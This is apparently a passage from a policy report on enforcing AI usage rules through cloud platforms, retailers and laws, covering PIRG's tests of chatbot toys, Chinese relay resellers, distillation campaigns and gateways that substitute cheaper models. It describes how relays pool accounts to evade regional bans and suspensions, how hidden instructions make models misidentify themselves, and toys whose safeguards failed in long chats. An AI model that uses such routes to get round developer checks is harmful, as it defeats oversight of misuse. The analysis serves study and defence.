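The argument for giving platforms this job is in some ways stronger than that for auditing smelters. A smelter's auditor visits occasionally and examines a sample of transactions, whereas a platform can check each request as it arrives. It can also identify and block the account paying for the request. When Anthropic needed to withdraw Fable 5 from Bedrock in June, AWS could do it for every customer at once.

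A platform can also enforce an obligation through a required setting. According to AWS (2026), Anthropic classifies its most powerful models as "Covered Models", which carry extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever they're offered. On Bedrock, an integrator can't use these models until it accepts the review condition. In the earlier calculation across tiers, this brings the chance of passing on that obligation close to 100% for one step.

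Confidentiality is the objection with the most evidence. Many companies chose Bedrock because the developer couldn't see their data. When AWS began sending prompts to Anthropic, Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, wrote that this had reduced Bedrock to "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". A German Reddit user called the change a deal-breaker and guessed that many other companies in Germany and Europe would feel the same. American healthcare organisations need a special contract with any company that handles their patients' data, and those that had one with AWS didn't necessarily have one with Anthropic. Anthropic still processes the data on Azure, and a consultant wrote on Reddit that a large Dutch bank had refused to use Claude for this reason.

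AWS's solution of reviewing the traffic itself answers much of this objection, but it divides the evidence among the platforms. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three platforms investigates an account after 20 suspicious requests in a month. Someone who sends 15 through each would not be investigated by any of them, while a single company that saw all 45 would notice. This problem follows from Anthropic's own argument about misuse spread across accounts. Platforms could reduce it by sharing warnings about suspicious accounts without sharing the prompts.

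Platforms also have commercial reasons to be lenient. They earn money from each request, and a large integrator may also buy storage and computing from them. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google is also an investor in Anthropic, so all three benefit when the developers grow. Platforms could lose more than one customer in a public scandal, which gives them a reason to be strict. But Microsoft's lawsuit is weak evidence that a platform will confront its own customers, because the defendants were using other people's accounts.

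Even a strict platform can't see the finished product, so it is no more able than the developer to notice the tax app's missing accountant. AWS acknowledges that models' safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate business need. A police analyst studying threats may submit much the same text as someone making them. The platform would have to ask the customer and usually trust the answer. Platforms are probably the second-best place, after the developer, to check for harms that appear in the text, but for duties about how an app works, they can do little more than collect customers' promises to comply.

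Strict checks can also drive customers away. OpenAI now distributes its models through several clouds, so a customer that one platform suspends can apply to another. The customer can also download an open-weight model or buy from an unauthorised reseller. If it uses a gateway that buys from the platform that suspended it, its requests may reach that platform again under the gateway's account, mixed with those of thousands of other customers.

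## AI toys built on models that were not meant for children

Developers and cloud platforms rarely see the finished products that other firms build on their models. Outsiders can do some of the missing checks on toys at low cost, because anyone can buy a talking teddy bear and ask it questions. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has tested toys with built-in AI chatbots since 2025. After the first tests, OpenAI cut off a toy maker, and after the latest ones, Amazon removed most such toys for children from its website.

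### The Kumma bear

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG's annual safety report. They could fully test only three, because the fourth kept losing its internet connection. One of the three was Kumma, a $99 stuffed bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could switch to other models on a web page.

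In short conversations, Kumma tended to give some information about a mature topic and then change the subject. With GPT-4o, it also said where knives, pills, matches and plastic bags were likely to be in a home. When the researchers switched to a Mistral model, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, addressed to "little buddy". The safeguards got much worse in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. With GPT-4o, Kumma discussed sexual practices in graphic detail and brought up some that the researchers had not mentioned. OpenAI had acknowledged that August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

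The other two toys, a robot called Miko 3 and a stuffed rocket from the company Curio, refused most questions of this kind. Curio's fine print listed OpenAI among the companies that might receive a child's data, so the rocket may have used technology similar to Kumma's. If so, much of the difference came from the toy makers' own safeguards. Murray and colleagues cautioned that the toys' answers varied between attempts, and that a child was unlikely to ask about sex the way the researchers did.

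PIRG published the report on 13 November 2025. Within days, OpenAI suspended FoloToy and told reporters that FoloToy had violated OpenAI's policies, according to Michigan Public (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and promised a safety audit of its whole range. The audit took a week, and the Kumma bear was back on sale before the end of the month with what FoloToy described as stronger content filters. The bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes when PIRG tested it again in December, according to the news article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

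### Which model the bear runs on

It is less clear which model the bear was using by then. Some reports said Kumma ran on Coze, ByteDance's platform for building chatbots, and others said it ran on newer OpenAI models. The reports of OpenAI models were based on FoloToy's web page for choosing a model. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore reported that the page offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. Neither FoloToy nor OpenAI answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension.

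In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. The headline about restored access therefore overstated the evidence. The confirmed facts are that Kumma used GPT-4o by default in the November tests, that OpenAI suspended FoloToy, and that FoloToy kept claiming to offer OpenAI's models.

PIRG considered several explanations. FoloToy's claim could have been false, or the company could have opened a new account under another name. It could have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which run without OpenAI's servers, though GPT-5.1 is not one of them. It could also have bought access through a gateway or reseller, using the intermediary's account. OpenAI gave PIRG no explanation that would settle the matter.

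The suspension was a weaker sanction than it looked, because a toy maker that loses one supplier can keep selling the same bear with another company's model. FoloToy already offered models from more than one developer, and the instructions for lighting a match had come from a Mistral model.

### Signing up as a toy maker

PIRG next tested how easily a new toy maker could get access to AI models. For the March 2026 report *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, its researchers applied for developer accounts with five AI companies. The results below come from Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

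| Company | Age rule | What it asked a new developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No one under 13 on its own chatbot | Basic details, such as an email address and a credit card number |
| Meta | No one under 13 on its own chatbot | The same |
| xAI | No one under 13 on its own chatbot | The same |
| Google | Developers may not use its AI in products for minors | The same |
| Anthropic | No one under 18 on its own chatbot | Also how the applicant would use the model, and whether the product was for minors |

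Once they had access, the researchers used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

Da Costa's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG also found more than 20 toys on the market that were linked to ChatGPT, and at least five whose makers claimed to use Google's Gemini models. These counts depend partly on what toy makers say about their own products, which can be unreliable, as FoloToy's disputed claim shows. But if even one of the Gemini claims is true, a toy maker is openly breaking Google's rule.

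OpenAI replied that its policies on protecting minors apply to every developer, that it acts against those who violate them, and that it runs classifiers (automated filters) to detect harmful uses. It did not say that it would start asking new developers whether their product was for children.

Anthropic's question is a modest check, because an applicant can lie and a company that buys through a gateway never sees the form. But the developer can use honest answers to decide which accounts to monitor more closely, and a false answer is a simple reason to close an account. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, said that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has declared they are making a product for children. Asking takes almost no effort, so it's hard to see a good reason for the other four developers to leave the question out.

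OpenAI's November 2026 policy probably doesn't change this, because a teddy bear would most likely count as an application, and applications don't need advance approval.

### Two sets of rules for one model

The age limits in the table apply mainly to people who use a developer's own chatbot. A toy maker is an adult business customer that pays for access to the model under a different agreement. The child who talks to the toy never opens an account, so the developer does not ask her age.

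OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that no one under 13 may use any of its models. When PIRG asked why toy makers could build on them, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require companies that deploy its models to "keep minors safe" and avoid exposing them to graphic or sexual content. So one step down the chain, a ban on use by young children becomes a duty to make the product safe for them. The toy maker still has a duty, but it is harder to meet and to check than the ban.

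There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because the company that builds a product from a general model can restrict the topics, adjust the answers to the child's age and keep the conversations short. Miko 3 retained little of what a user had said after a few prompts, which made it less engaging but also made its conversations less likely to drift. OpenAI also gives developers tools for detecting harmful content. Some products for children could be useful, too. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved the results of primary school pupils learning English.

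Cross objects that AI companies which have not released a child-safe version of their own chatbots are leaving the job to firms they haven't vetted. This seems right for small toy makers. OpenAI has far more staff and data than FoloToy, and it had not offered its own chatbot to children under 13. PIRG also couldn't establish whether toy makers had to use OpenAI's detection tools, or whether any did.

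A developer can also catch this kind of failure more easily than one like the tax app's missing accountant, because Kumma's failures were in the conversation itself. One of the exchanges about sex began with Peppa Pig, a cartoon character popular with small children. A filter on OpenAI's servers could in principle have detected that combination. OpenAI may have had concerns about FoloToy earlier, but the suspension it announced came only after PIRG had published.

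### The retest of November 2026

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) summarises the results. Kumma did well, cutting off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats.

Two other toys failed badly. The GoLabs AI Panda, which costs $120, listed ten places to look for knives around the house and explained how to light a match. Alilo markets its Smart AI Bunny for children as young as three, but the toy said where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags. Both toys also gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable the longer a conversation went on, as Kumma's had the year before.

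PIRG had already got sexual content from the same bunny in 2025, and that December an Alilo spokesperson told NBC News that the company was carrying out "a rigorous and detailed review". PIRG concluded in its 2026 report that whatever Alilo had changed was not enough.

Other problems were unrelated to the model's answers. Curio's rocket and a robotic pet from Ropet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Ropet toy also photographed a researcher while in a mode that Ropet says prevents this. The developer of a language model would probably never learn of such a fault, because the camera is part of the toy.

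Like PIRG, Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, found that safeguards are unreliable. It judged 27% of the AI toy responses in its tests inappropriate for children, even though the toys had guardrails.

A good result in a test like PIRG's is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a small test, like a small audit sample, can easily miss a rare fault. If a toy went wrong in, say, one in 20 long conversations, a tester who held ten of them would have about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. So Kumma has probably improved, but the test results don't make that certain.

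### Retailers as enforcers

On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys that children under 16 were likely to use until independent tests showed the toys were safe. They had counted over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while giving its age range as 16 to 18. One plush bunny for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT.

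Amazon at first said only that sellers must comply with the law, but by 2 December it was removing the toys. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that brands must now get Amazon's approval before selling AI toys there and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. The removed toys included those from Alilo, GoLabs, Ropet, Curio and Miko, according to Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that helped organise the letter. Fairplay added that a few toys were still on sale and that eBay had not taken similar action. eBay had told The Guardian that it continually evaluates its policies and complies with the law.

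Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI toys marketed to children unless they meet its certification requirements. Walmart and Macy's tightened their rules about two weeks before Amazon did, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026).

A large retailer has an advantage over a model developer here because it knows the product is a toy. The seller has to describe it, give an age range and show a picture. Amazon can also limit sales by small brands that have no shops of their own. Under its new approval process, Amazon asks toy companies for roughly what four of the five AI companies in PIRG's test did not ask for. It has not explained how it will decide which toys to approve.

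However, the removals covered toys from Miko and Curio, which had resisted most of PIRG's questions in 2025, as well as the two toys that failed worst in 2026. Miko says PIRG credited it with the most consistent safeguards in its new report, and PIRG did note improvements in the Miko 3, such as an option to switch the chatbot off. A company gains little from investing in safeguards if it loses its listing anyway. Similarly, mines that were not funding armed conflict lost business when buyers gave up on all Congolese ore. Amazon's approval process could restore the incentive to invest in safeguards if it approves safer toys and rejects the others.

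Fairplay objects to AI toys as such, because it thinks they displace the human relationships and offline play that children need. Murray and colleagues raised a related worry in 2025, because Miko 3 sometimes responded to a researcher's goodbye by expressing sadness. A filter for sexual content would not address either concern, so even a toy that passed all of PIRG's content tests would not satisfy these critics.

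Retailers also can't control toys they don't sell. In 2025 PIRG bought Kumma from FoloToy's website, which shipped it from China. Amazon still lists AI companions for adults, so a seller might try to get a children's toy back on the site by describing it as a product for adults. The listings with an age range of 16 to 18 suggest that some sellers already think this way.

### California and New York

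Two American states have gone further than the retailers. California's legislature passed SB 867 on 31 August 2026 with no votes against. The bill bans making or selling toys with a built-in companion chatbot for children under 16 (Kantra, 2026, *California moves to ban AI chatbot toys for kids under 16*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, and the ban runs for four years from 1 January 2027.

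An earlier version of the bill covered toys for anyone under 18, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. The earlier version also relied on an existing law that allows private lawsuits. A successful plaintiff could get a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If the final law keeps this mechanism, parents could sue without proving a large financial loss.

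New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law on 24 November. For five years from 22 February 2027, it bans the manufacture, distribution and sale of certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. A toy for 14-year-olds could therefore be legal in New York and illegal in California.

Both laws put the duty on the companies that make and sell the toys, not on the developer of the model inside, so they give the developer no new reason to ask its customers what they are building. Targeting toy companies makes the laws easier to enforce, since an inspector can find a toy on a shelf without knowing which model it uses. It also leaves the developer free to supply toy makers who sell elsewhere.

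The earlier version of the California bill defined a toy by the age group its manufacturer designed or intended it for. If that wording survived, a company could try to avoid the ban by labelling a plush bunny as suitable for ages 16 and up. A court could disregard the label and consider how the company advertises the bunny, but only if someone brought a case.

The California law is already affecting at least one large seller. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon will not sell the banned toys in the state once the law takes effect. Amazon's wider removals came four weeks before that date, just after PIRG's report, the coalition's letter and the signing in New York, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

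### What made Kumma safer

Kumma had improved by 12 December 2025, about a month after PIRG's first report. Amazon's removals and the two state laws came much later, so they cannot explain the improvement. The remaining explanations are OpenAI's suspension, the bad publicity, FoloToy's new filters and the possible change of model, all of which happened within a few weeks.

FoloToy could change the bear's filters or its model, and either the suspension or the publicity could have given it a reason to do so. OpenAI's suspension may have pushed FoloToy to write stricter filters, or it may have forced the company onto a different model that happened to be more cautious. Publicity alone might have had the same effect, since few parents would buy a bear that was in the news for talking about sex, especially in the weeks before Christmas.

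Alilo's bunny is the closest comparison. PIRG criticised it publicly too, and Alilo also promised a review, yet the bunny failed again a year later. This suggests that public criticism is not always enough. But the two companies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that the suspension made the difference.

If FoloToy still lets owners choose the model, a tester could easily put the same questions to the bear with each one. If only some models refused, the choice of model would matter most, and if all of them refused, FoloToy's filters would be the likelier explanation. It would be harder to find out why FoloToy acted, because OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, and nobody outside the two companies knows whether FoloToy had to fix the bear to get its access back.

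## Unauthorised resale of model access in China

PIRG could not establish whether FoloToy was buying access through a reseller after OpenAI suspended the company. Reselling American models is an established business in China. Resellers known as relay stations pool accounts with developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI and forward customers' requests through those accounts without the developers' permission. They operate fairly openly. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one ordinary Beijing office building sell access to Claude and other models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

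### Who sells and who buys

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a market in which most participants fill only one or two roles and never meet the rest. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, relied partly on informal conversations.

| Role | What it does | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Account supplier | Sells accounts to relay stations | What looks like an ordinary customer |
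| Relay station | Pools the accounts, takes payment in yuan and forwards requests | The relay's server and the pooled accounts |
| Secondary reseller | Buys access in bulk and sells it to individuals | Nothing |
| Customer | Writes code, runs an app or collects the model's answers | The text of the requests, but not who wrote them |

The customers include students, professors, hobbyists, programmers and companies that build the models into their own products. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says customers buy from a relay to get a lower price, to get round regional bans or, in some cases, to collect answers they can use to train another model.

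The price alone would attract many of them. Developers charge by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than a word. Qian reports that relays typically charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracked 49 relays and found that the ten cheapest had typical discounts of 94% to 98%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or roughly $60.

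Relays with a better reputation charge more. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts their price for Claude Opus 4.8 at $7.50 per million output tokens. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 costs $4.20, but the post suggests that it still struggles to compete.

Relays can charge these prices partly because they pay much less than the official rate for their accounts, some of which may involve fraud. Some also save money by substituting a cheaper model for the one they advertise. Relays could also earn money by selling records of customers' requests and the model's answers as training data. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from these sales, but Qian could not verify that relays sell such records systematically.

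China's Ministry of State Security also warned developers in June 2026 that some relays store data without adequate encryption, which could lead to leaks or illicit sales, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026). The ministry acknowledged that some operators are legitimate and advised developers to choose authorised platforms.

### What the developer loses

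When a request comes through a relay, the developer applies its rules to the relay instead of the customer. It checks the location of the relay's server, which may be in the United States, rather than the customer's location. It sets usage limits as if each account had one customer, when dozens may share it. If it finds misuse, it can identify the account but not the person who sent the request.

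Suppose 1,000 customers share 100 accounts, and the developer closes one account because a customer used it to ask for help with a cyberattack. That customer can continue through the other 99 accounts. The other 999 customers lose a little capacity, although most have probably done nothing worse than evade a regional ban.

*AI Service Proxies*, an entry in the catalogue of attack methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE, warns that this mixture of traffic makes malicious activity hard to detect. Anthropic once used Clio, its system for finding patterns across accounts, to find and ban a network generating search-engine spam. Qian argues that such systems work less well on misuse that looks less uniform than spam, and that banning accounts doesn't stop the people behind them.

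If a relay forwards a request to the real Claude, the model can still refuse, and Anthropic's filters can still block the answer. But rules that depend on who is asking fail, such as regional bans, extra access for vetted researchers, and the suspension of a particular offender. Qian's main safety concern is that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could hide behind a relay as easily as a programmer seeking a discount.

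### Counting the relays

The best measurement so far comes from the security company Team Cymru. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of internet scanning data, and that the count later rose to more than 80,000. The original 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them.

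These are counts of servers, not of businesses or customers. One operator may run many servers, and some Chinese developers run a relay only for themselves. The jump to 80,000 may reflect a longer search as well as market growth.

The scan could also have missed many relays. More than 99% of the first set ran one of two free programs by the same developer. Willison says resellers mostly use two other programs, so Team Cymru may have counted only part of the market.

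The company also looked at traffic in one cluster of relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. Seventeen relays sent requests directly to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4.

Team Cymru thinks the volume of data sent to Anthropic could be a sign of large-scale automated querying. But it couldn't read the requests or the answers, so it couldn't tell what anyone was using the models for. The 58-to-1 ratio of uploaded to downloaded data also fits ordinary programming, because a coding tool may send a lot of existing code to get a few new lines back. Someone collecting answers as training data would probably want longer answers.

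### Training rival models on the answers

Training one model on the answers of another is called distillation. Developers commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and some let customers do it too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI offers business customers distillation tools. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow customers to use their models' answers to build a competing model.

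In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages about 690 exchanges per account, which would not stand out for a busy programmer over a month or two.

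Relays played a large part in the campaigns. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests of AI companies with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in cryptocurrency payments, which rose above normal levels in the days after American model releases. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, says it can't confirm the cause from its data. Programmers eager to try a new model would cause the same rise.

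Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem because the new model is unlikely to keep the old one's safeguards. If so, Claude's abilities end up in a model that was never subject to Anthropic's usage policy, and cutting off accounts won't remove them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. It said it had "high confidence" in its attributions, some of which relied on matching data in the requests to particular employees, but it didn't publish the underlying records.

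In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) recounts that in late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. *Alibaba's Claude Hack*, from the Substack newsletter globeinteldesk, cites a letter to the Senate in which Anthropic put this campaign at more than 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. If the newsletter quotes the letter correctly, this campaign was larger than the three from February combined.

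In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made the broadest accusation, in a joint advisory (2026) on distillation. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, through cloud platforms, gateways and relays as well as direct accounts, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of these campaigns. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

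Parts of this advisory are careless. It dates DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of targets includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download without an account. These slips don't refute the main accusation, which fits what Anthropic had reported, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

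### Replies and doubts

The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that, in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. These replies are compatible only if the officials were defending distillation in general. Distillation is standard, but that doesn't show whether the companies used fraudulent accounts to do it.

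Some Western critics doubt Washington's position for other reasons. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, points out a double standard: Washington treats American companies' training on the world's writing as fair use but calls Chinese companies' training on American models' answers a "malicious attack". Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they commit to new restrictions. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several, a much weaker claim than the agencies'. Relays would still hide other kinds of misuse even if distillation turned out to matter little.

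### What the countermeasures have achieved

Anthropic's broadest measure is a ban, in force since 5 September 2025, on serving any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another unsupported region. Before that, a Chinese company could buy access openly through a foreign subsidiary. The ban has probably stopped some of this, because large companies with lawyers don't usually want to break a supplier's terms. But a relay has no reason to ask who owns its customers, so a company that loses its contract can still buy Claude from one.

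In April 2026 Anthropic also began asking selected users for a government ID and a live photo of themselves. *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* (Osawa) reports that a co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Anthropic's coding tool soon after Anthropic announced this policy, though he didn't know whether the policy was the reason.

If identity checks had made accounts scarce, relays should have raised their prices. Qian still found prices of around a tenth of the official rate after the checks began, and Lenhard found even lower ones in June. These are snapshots from different sets of relays, so prices could have risen modestly, but the figures don't suggest a serious shortage.

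The checks may also have harmed people who have nothing to do with AI. They create demand for real people's documents and faces, and Qian warns that criminals could reuse these to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes. Many of the people affected live in poor countries and would face the legal consequences themselves.

Closing accounts seems to have had little lasting effect. Anthropic says a new account replaces each one it bans, and Qian reports that suppliers can help set up a new relay within hours. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, four months after it had publicly accused Moonshot. If the agencies are right, neither the accusation nor account closures stopped the company.

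Developers can also share indicators, such as the internet addresses of known relays. Anthropic shares them with other AI developers, cloud platforms and the authorities. Some of its partners had seen the same actors on their own systems, which helped Anthropic identify who was behind the campaigns. Team Cymru has given the addresses it found to the AI providers concerned. The White House memo promised more such sharing, but a commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, described the promised actions as underwhelming. Sharing has helped with attribution, but its effect on access is unknown, and an operator can always move to a new address.

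The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful as training data. This could work without closing any accounts. But when a relay mixes its customers' requests, some of the altered answers may go to a student or a programmer, who would not know that they were worse.

Relay hosting has no choke point comparable to the smelters. The software is concentrated, but developers have copied the main program more than 8,000 times, so removing the original would not remove the relays. Payment may be a better place to intervene. Relays commonly take WeChat Pay and Alipay, which are both Chinese, so China could probably do more than the United States to shrink the market, at least for customers who don't want to pay in cryptocurrency. Chainalysis found that 40 of the 100 relays it surveyed also accepted cryptocurrency. Most relays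 lack the registration that Chinese law requires of AI services, but Qian thinks the government has little desire to stop developers using American models, and the security ministry's warning was about leaks of Chinese data.

It is hard to tell from the available figures how much use these measures prevented and how much they only moved elsewhere. Repeating Team Cymru's scan and recording relay prices before and after a crackdown could give a reasonable estimate. If the number of working relays fell and prices rose, the crackdown would have stopped some use. It would have achieved very little if the relays had only moved to other networks and charged the same prices.

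### Proposals for new legal duties

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) makes clear that the companies themselves impose the general bans on people in China using models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Chainalysis's statement that the US government bars this use is therefore too broad. A developer can close an account that breaks its terms or sue the owner, but a prosecutor needs a law that the reseller has broken.

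Feldman argued in Lawfare on 23 November 2026 that the US government already has the tools to pursue the resellers. Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen Azure keys shows that companies have some such tools too, but many relay operators are hard for American courts to reach.

Others want new duties for the intermediaries. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, recommends regulating the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors. Firms along the chain would have to know who their vendors are and disclose their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. The recommendation draws on the council's research into the spyware market, where companies change their structure faster than governments can update lists of banned firms.

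A know-your-customer duty would apply the same idea in the other direction. A cloud platform would have to verify the gateways it sells to, and each gateway would have to verify its own customers, as banks already do. The duty would suit authorised resellers, which have contracts and reputations to lose, and would make it harder for them to supply a relay and claim they didn't know. A relay in Beijing would ignore the duty, since many of its customers use it because they can't pass such checks.

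People who complied would lose some privacy, because each new firm that checks passports could leak them, and small gateways may protect documents less well than banks do. Legitimate users could also lose access. The LessWrong poster complains of being unable to buy from Anthropic legitimately, and a rule that assigned responsibility by nationality would create more such cases. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate in April 2026 that academics also distil major companies' models for research, which people in the field largely accept as long as the result doesn't compete commercially. A rule that treated any bulk collection of answers as suspicious would catch these researchers too.

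A developer could reduce these costs by checking only heavy users. But the accounts Anthropic described in February averaged about 690 exchanges each, so a threshold of 1,000 per account would have missed many of them. A lower threshold would catch more of these accounts, but also many ordinary programmers. The developer could instead apply the threshold to the combined use of linked accounts, but would then have to work out which accounts belong to the same relay.

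## Gateways that serve a different model from the one sold

Some relay stations answer with a cheaper model than the one they advertise, which overcharges customers and can also affect safety. A developer tests a particular model for safety and trains it to refuse certain requests, so a user who is served a substitute gets whatever safeguards the substitute happens to have. The developer of the advertised model never receives the request, so it can't block the answer or suspend the customer.

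Substitution therefore bypasses even the refusals that a developer trains into its model, which would otherwise reach the user without any contract terms. Like an ore tag, the model name returned with each answer is only a claim about origin, and it proves little because the gateway can insert any name.

### Disclosed and undisclosed routing

OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway, reports which company ran the model for each response. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which they define as services that sell access through their own accounts or credits, get around developers' regional restrictions, and don't disclose where they send requests. The definition excludes OpenRouter and cloud platforms such as Azure.

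The researchers started with the published code behind papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an online service, 21 relied on a shadow API. They then searched for the same web addresses elsewhere and found 17 such services, used in 187 papers. Conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

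### How fingerprinting works

Customers can't reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that three models became much less likely to identify themselves correctly when given a hidden instruction to say they were Meta's Llama.

Model fingerprinting instead relies on patterns in a model's output that are harder to fake. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100, 30 times each. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often and Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often, while GPT-4o gave several different answers, including 37, 42 and 57.

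Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, base a statistical test on such habits. The auditor chooses five questions, each with a short list of possible answers, and asks a trusted service each one 1,000 times to build a reusable reference. The auditor then asks the gateway each question 50 times and compares the two sets of answers.

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that an auditor asks both services to pick a colour 50 times.

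| Answer | Official service | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 40 | 25 |
| Green | 8 | 15 |
| Red | 2 | 10 |

Together the two services answered "blue" 65 times, so if they give each answer at the same rate, the expected count is about 32.5 for each. For each of the six counts, the auditor takes the difference from the expected count, squares it and divides by the expected count. The results add up to about 10.9. If the two services did give each answer at the same rate, chance would produce a total this large only about 0.4% of the time.

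The auditor then combines the results from the five questions using a formula that gives most weight to the clearest differences. If the other four results were each an unremarkable 50%, the combined figure would be about 2%. The auditor would flag the gateway because this is below the usual 5% threshold.

The test is cheap. Miao and colleagues estimated that 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. In the laboratory, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for those models when the gateway served either the advertised model or one of 15 others.

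However, a flag only shows that the gateway behaves differently from the reference. Miao and colleagues also tested the right model with different instructions and settings. Large changes, such as giving the model a persona, made the test flag GPT-6 Sol every time, and even small changes sometimes triggered a flag. A gateway that adds its own instructions could therefore fail the test while serving the model it advertises.

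Legitimate suppliers of the same model can also differ. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of companies that ran the same model on OpenRouter, and ten pairs differed more than some pairs of unrelated models do. Even GPT-4 from Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were much further apart than two samples from one model usually are. Bruckner suggests innocent explanations, such as updated or compressed versions of a model. The difference might still matter to a customer who needs a model to behave exactly as its developer tested it.

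The test also requires a reference the auditor can trust, usually the developer's own service, which many relay customers don't have access to.

### What three shadow services delivered

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues audited three popular shadow services by testing eight models on each. This gave 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model as sold by one service. They used an older fingerprinting method, which measures the distance between a model's written answers and those of known models.

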